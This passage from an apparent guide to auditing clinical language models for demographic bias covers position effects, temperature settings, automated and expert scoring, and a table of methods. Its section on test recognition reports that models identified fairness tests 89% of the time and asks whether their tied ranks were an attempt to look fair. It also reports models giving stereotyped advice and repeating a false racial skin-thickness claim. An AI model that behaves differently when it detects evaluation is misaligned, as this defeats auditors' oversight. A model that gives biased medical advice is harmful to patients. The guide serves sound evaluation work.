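In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference between those figures could be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that position mattered at least about as much as the name. An auditor who has a model rank patients should therefore put each group in each position equally often. Young and Matthews cite the study as evidence that the choice between ratings and rankings can matter as much as demographics, but the study doesn't show this, because changing the format had no clear effect on how the models treated any group.

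A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four copies of one application under names from four racial groups, then asked them in a separate session what the request was for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all four applicants equally every time, which doesn't show how they would treat applicants in practice. But they also gave equal ranks every time when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may be a sensible response to otherwise identical text rather than an attempt to look fair.

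Varying the quality of the applications solved both problems. The models no longer gave tied ranks, and in answer to an open-ended question, they described only 2% of these requests as fairness tests. They never described requests about a single application that way. When the researchers instead used a multiple-choice question that included "a test of fairness" as an option, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised comparisons, but also for 74% of comparisons in which all the names came from one group. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has noticed the test should therefore ask an open-ended question.

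### Testing the system that the hospital will use

An audit's results apply only to the configuration tested, which includes the model version, prompt, reasoning setting and temperature (randomness). In a small follow-up with two models, Vohra and Ravikiran found that turning reasoning on reduced the advantage of Black names in hiring from 0.075 points to 0.009.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, can reduce the noise but doesn't always eliminate it. In three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, it removed all disagreement between repeated runs. But the answers of a model on a commercial service still differed between runs in 2.3% of comparisons, because rounding in the calculations can vary with how the service groups its requests.

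A test at temperature zero can also hide or exaggerate a bias. A model that orders a drug screen with probability 0.30 for white patients and 0.40 for Black patients would never order one at temperature zero, since "no" is the more likely answer for both. If the probabilities were 0.45 and 0.55, it would order one for every Black patient and no white patient. The gap is 10 points in each case, but an auditor would measure no gap in the first and a gap of 100 points in the second. An auditor should use temperature zero only if the hospital will run the model at that setting.

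The same applies to taking a majority vote over several runs. Voting over five runs reduced the main model's floor by 39%, but that result applies only to a system that votes. A hospital's product may also look up guidelines, check orders or filter answers, and a test of the model alone leaves out these steps. Companies can update a model without changing its name, so the hospital should repeat the audit whenever any part of the system may have changed.

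### Checking what the model writes

All of these tests would miss a bias that appears only in the wording. Akhras and colleagues asked GPT-4o in July 2024 whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in a lot of pain. It answered yes for both a white patient and a Hispanic patient, but for the Hispanic patient it also advised the doctor to consider "cultural factors" and address possible fears of addiction. All three physicians identified this as a stereotype.

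The easiest way to search for such differences is to have software measure how similar two explanations are. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-4.1's explanations in *MEDEQUALQA*, changing only the patient's pronouns in 2,000 medical questions and in many shortened versions of them. Similarity averaged about 0.85, where 1 means the same meaning. The researchers then read a sample of the less similar pairs and found that the model sometimes emphasised a different symptom, changed the order of the next steps or left out part of the treatment plan, even when the diagnosis stayed the same.

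They did not measure how much the explanations vary when the question stays the same, so the pronouns may have had little to do with these differences. Some differences may also be correct. For example, one finding associated with a change of emphasis was hirsutism, or male-pattern hair growth in a woman, which makes no sense as a symptom in a man.

Software can also measure how hard an answer is to read. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) had Llama 3 8B write 42,000 answers for 84 patient profiles that varied in age, sex and ethnicity. They scored the answers on a reading-ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text and ordinary prose usually falls between 0 and 100. The average was 5.9 for men, 4.8 for women and −3.5 for intersex people. Answers for Indigenous patients were also longer and harder to read, especially about mental health.

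A yes-or-no test would miss a difference in how easy the answers are to read, and that difference could matter to patients. But the study has two weaknesses. Each profile had its own set of questions, so the answers are not matched pairs. The reading score also penalises long words and sentences, so an answer that repeats "Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander" will score worse than one that repeats "White" even if the advice is identical. An auditor could avoid both problems by asking the same questions for every profile and replacing each group name with the same placeholder before scoring.

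Neither kind of score shows whether a difference amounts to a stereotype. To judge that, Purkayastha and colleagues tested six models on 150 exam questions, each with six combinations of race and sex, and had another model, GPT-4o mini, compare every explanation with one for a patient whose race and sex weren't given. It reported a stereotype in 3,128 of 5,400 comparisons, or 58%. The paper reports that the final answer changed in 20.3% of comparisons overall, but its figures for individual models average 36%, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy. Even at the higher rate, more than 1,000 of the reported stereotypes must have occurred where the answer didn't change.

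It is unclear how many of these are real. No clinician checked them, and 1,932 fell into a category called "Other". In the question about the 25-year-old woman with double vision, the judging model labelled an explanation that favoured a tumour as a stereotype about white men in one comparison and about Black women in another. A judging model like this is useful for choosing which answers a person should read, but its count does not measure bias.

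### Using expert raters

Experts can judge whether a remark is unfair, but they often disagree. Akhras and colleagues had their three physicians rate GPT-4o's answers to the 84 pairs. Of all the ratings, 26% reported bias. By majority vote, 15% of the pairs were biased, and at least one physician found bias in 57%. Auditors could report any of these figures as the bias rate, so they should choose one beforehand and publish all three. The physicians' most common complaint was that an answer might lead doctors to withhold care from one of the patients.

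*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* introduced the rating forms that Akhras and colleagues used, along with EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions with 4,619 examples in total. When Med-PaLM 2 answered the handwritten pairs of questions, physicians found bias in 12.7% of the paired answers, and health equity experts found it in 18.3%. The researchers designed most of the questions to provoke bias, so a hospital can't use these rates to predict how often bias will occur in ordinary use. When health equity experts rated single answers, they found bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions but only 3.0% of answers to common health searches.

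Raters also miss biased answers. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false claim that Black and white people have skin of different thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five health equity experts marked the answer as biased. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended the outdated, race-adjusted kidney formula. Checking answers against a list of known false claims would have caught both errors, so an audit should do this before sending answers to raters.

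An audit also needs a baseline for how often raters report bias when the prompt hasn't changed. To measure this, an auditor could mix in pairs of answers to the same prompt and hide the patients' identities where possible. Akhras and colleagues reran their prompts and found that the meaning of the answers barely changed (average similarity was about 0.95), but they did not have the physicians rate the reruns.

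### What each method catches and misses

No single method covers every form of subtle bias, so the choice of method depends on which form would do the most harm in the model's planned use.

| Method | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate compared with both floors | Large effects, even if they go in opposite directions | Small effects, and which group is worse off |
| McNemar's test on many cases | A consistent shift in a yes-or-no decision | Effects that cancel out across cases, and biased wording |
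| Equivalence test | Nothing new, but can show that a difference is too small to matter | Anything outside the tested cases, cues and settings |
| Names, dialect and other proxy cues | Bias that a stated label doesn't trigger | Whether race, class or something else caused it |
| Counting invented patients | A skewed picture of who has a disease | Whether the skew affects decisions |
| Automatic comparison of explanations | Changes in emphasis, length or reading level | Whether a change is justified |
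| Expert ratings | Loaded wording and unequal detail | Some familiar myths, and differences in rates across many answers |
| Inspecting activations | Associations that the model doesn't write down | Models whose weights are private |
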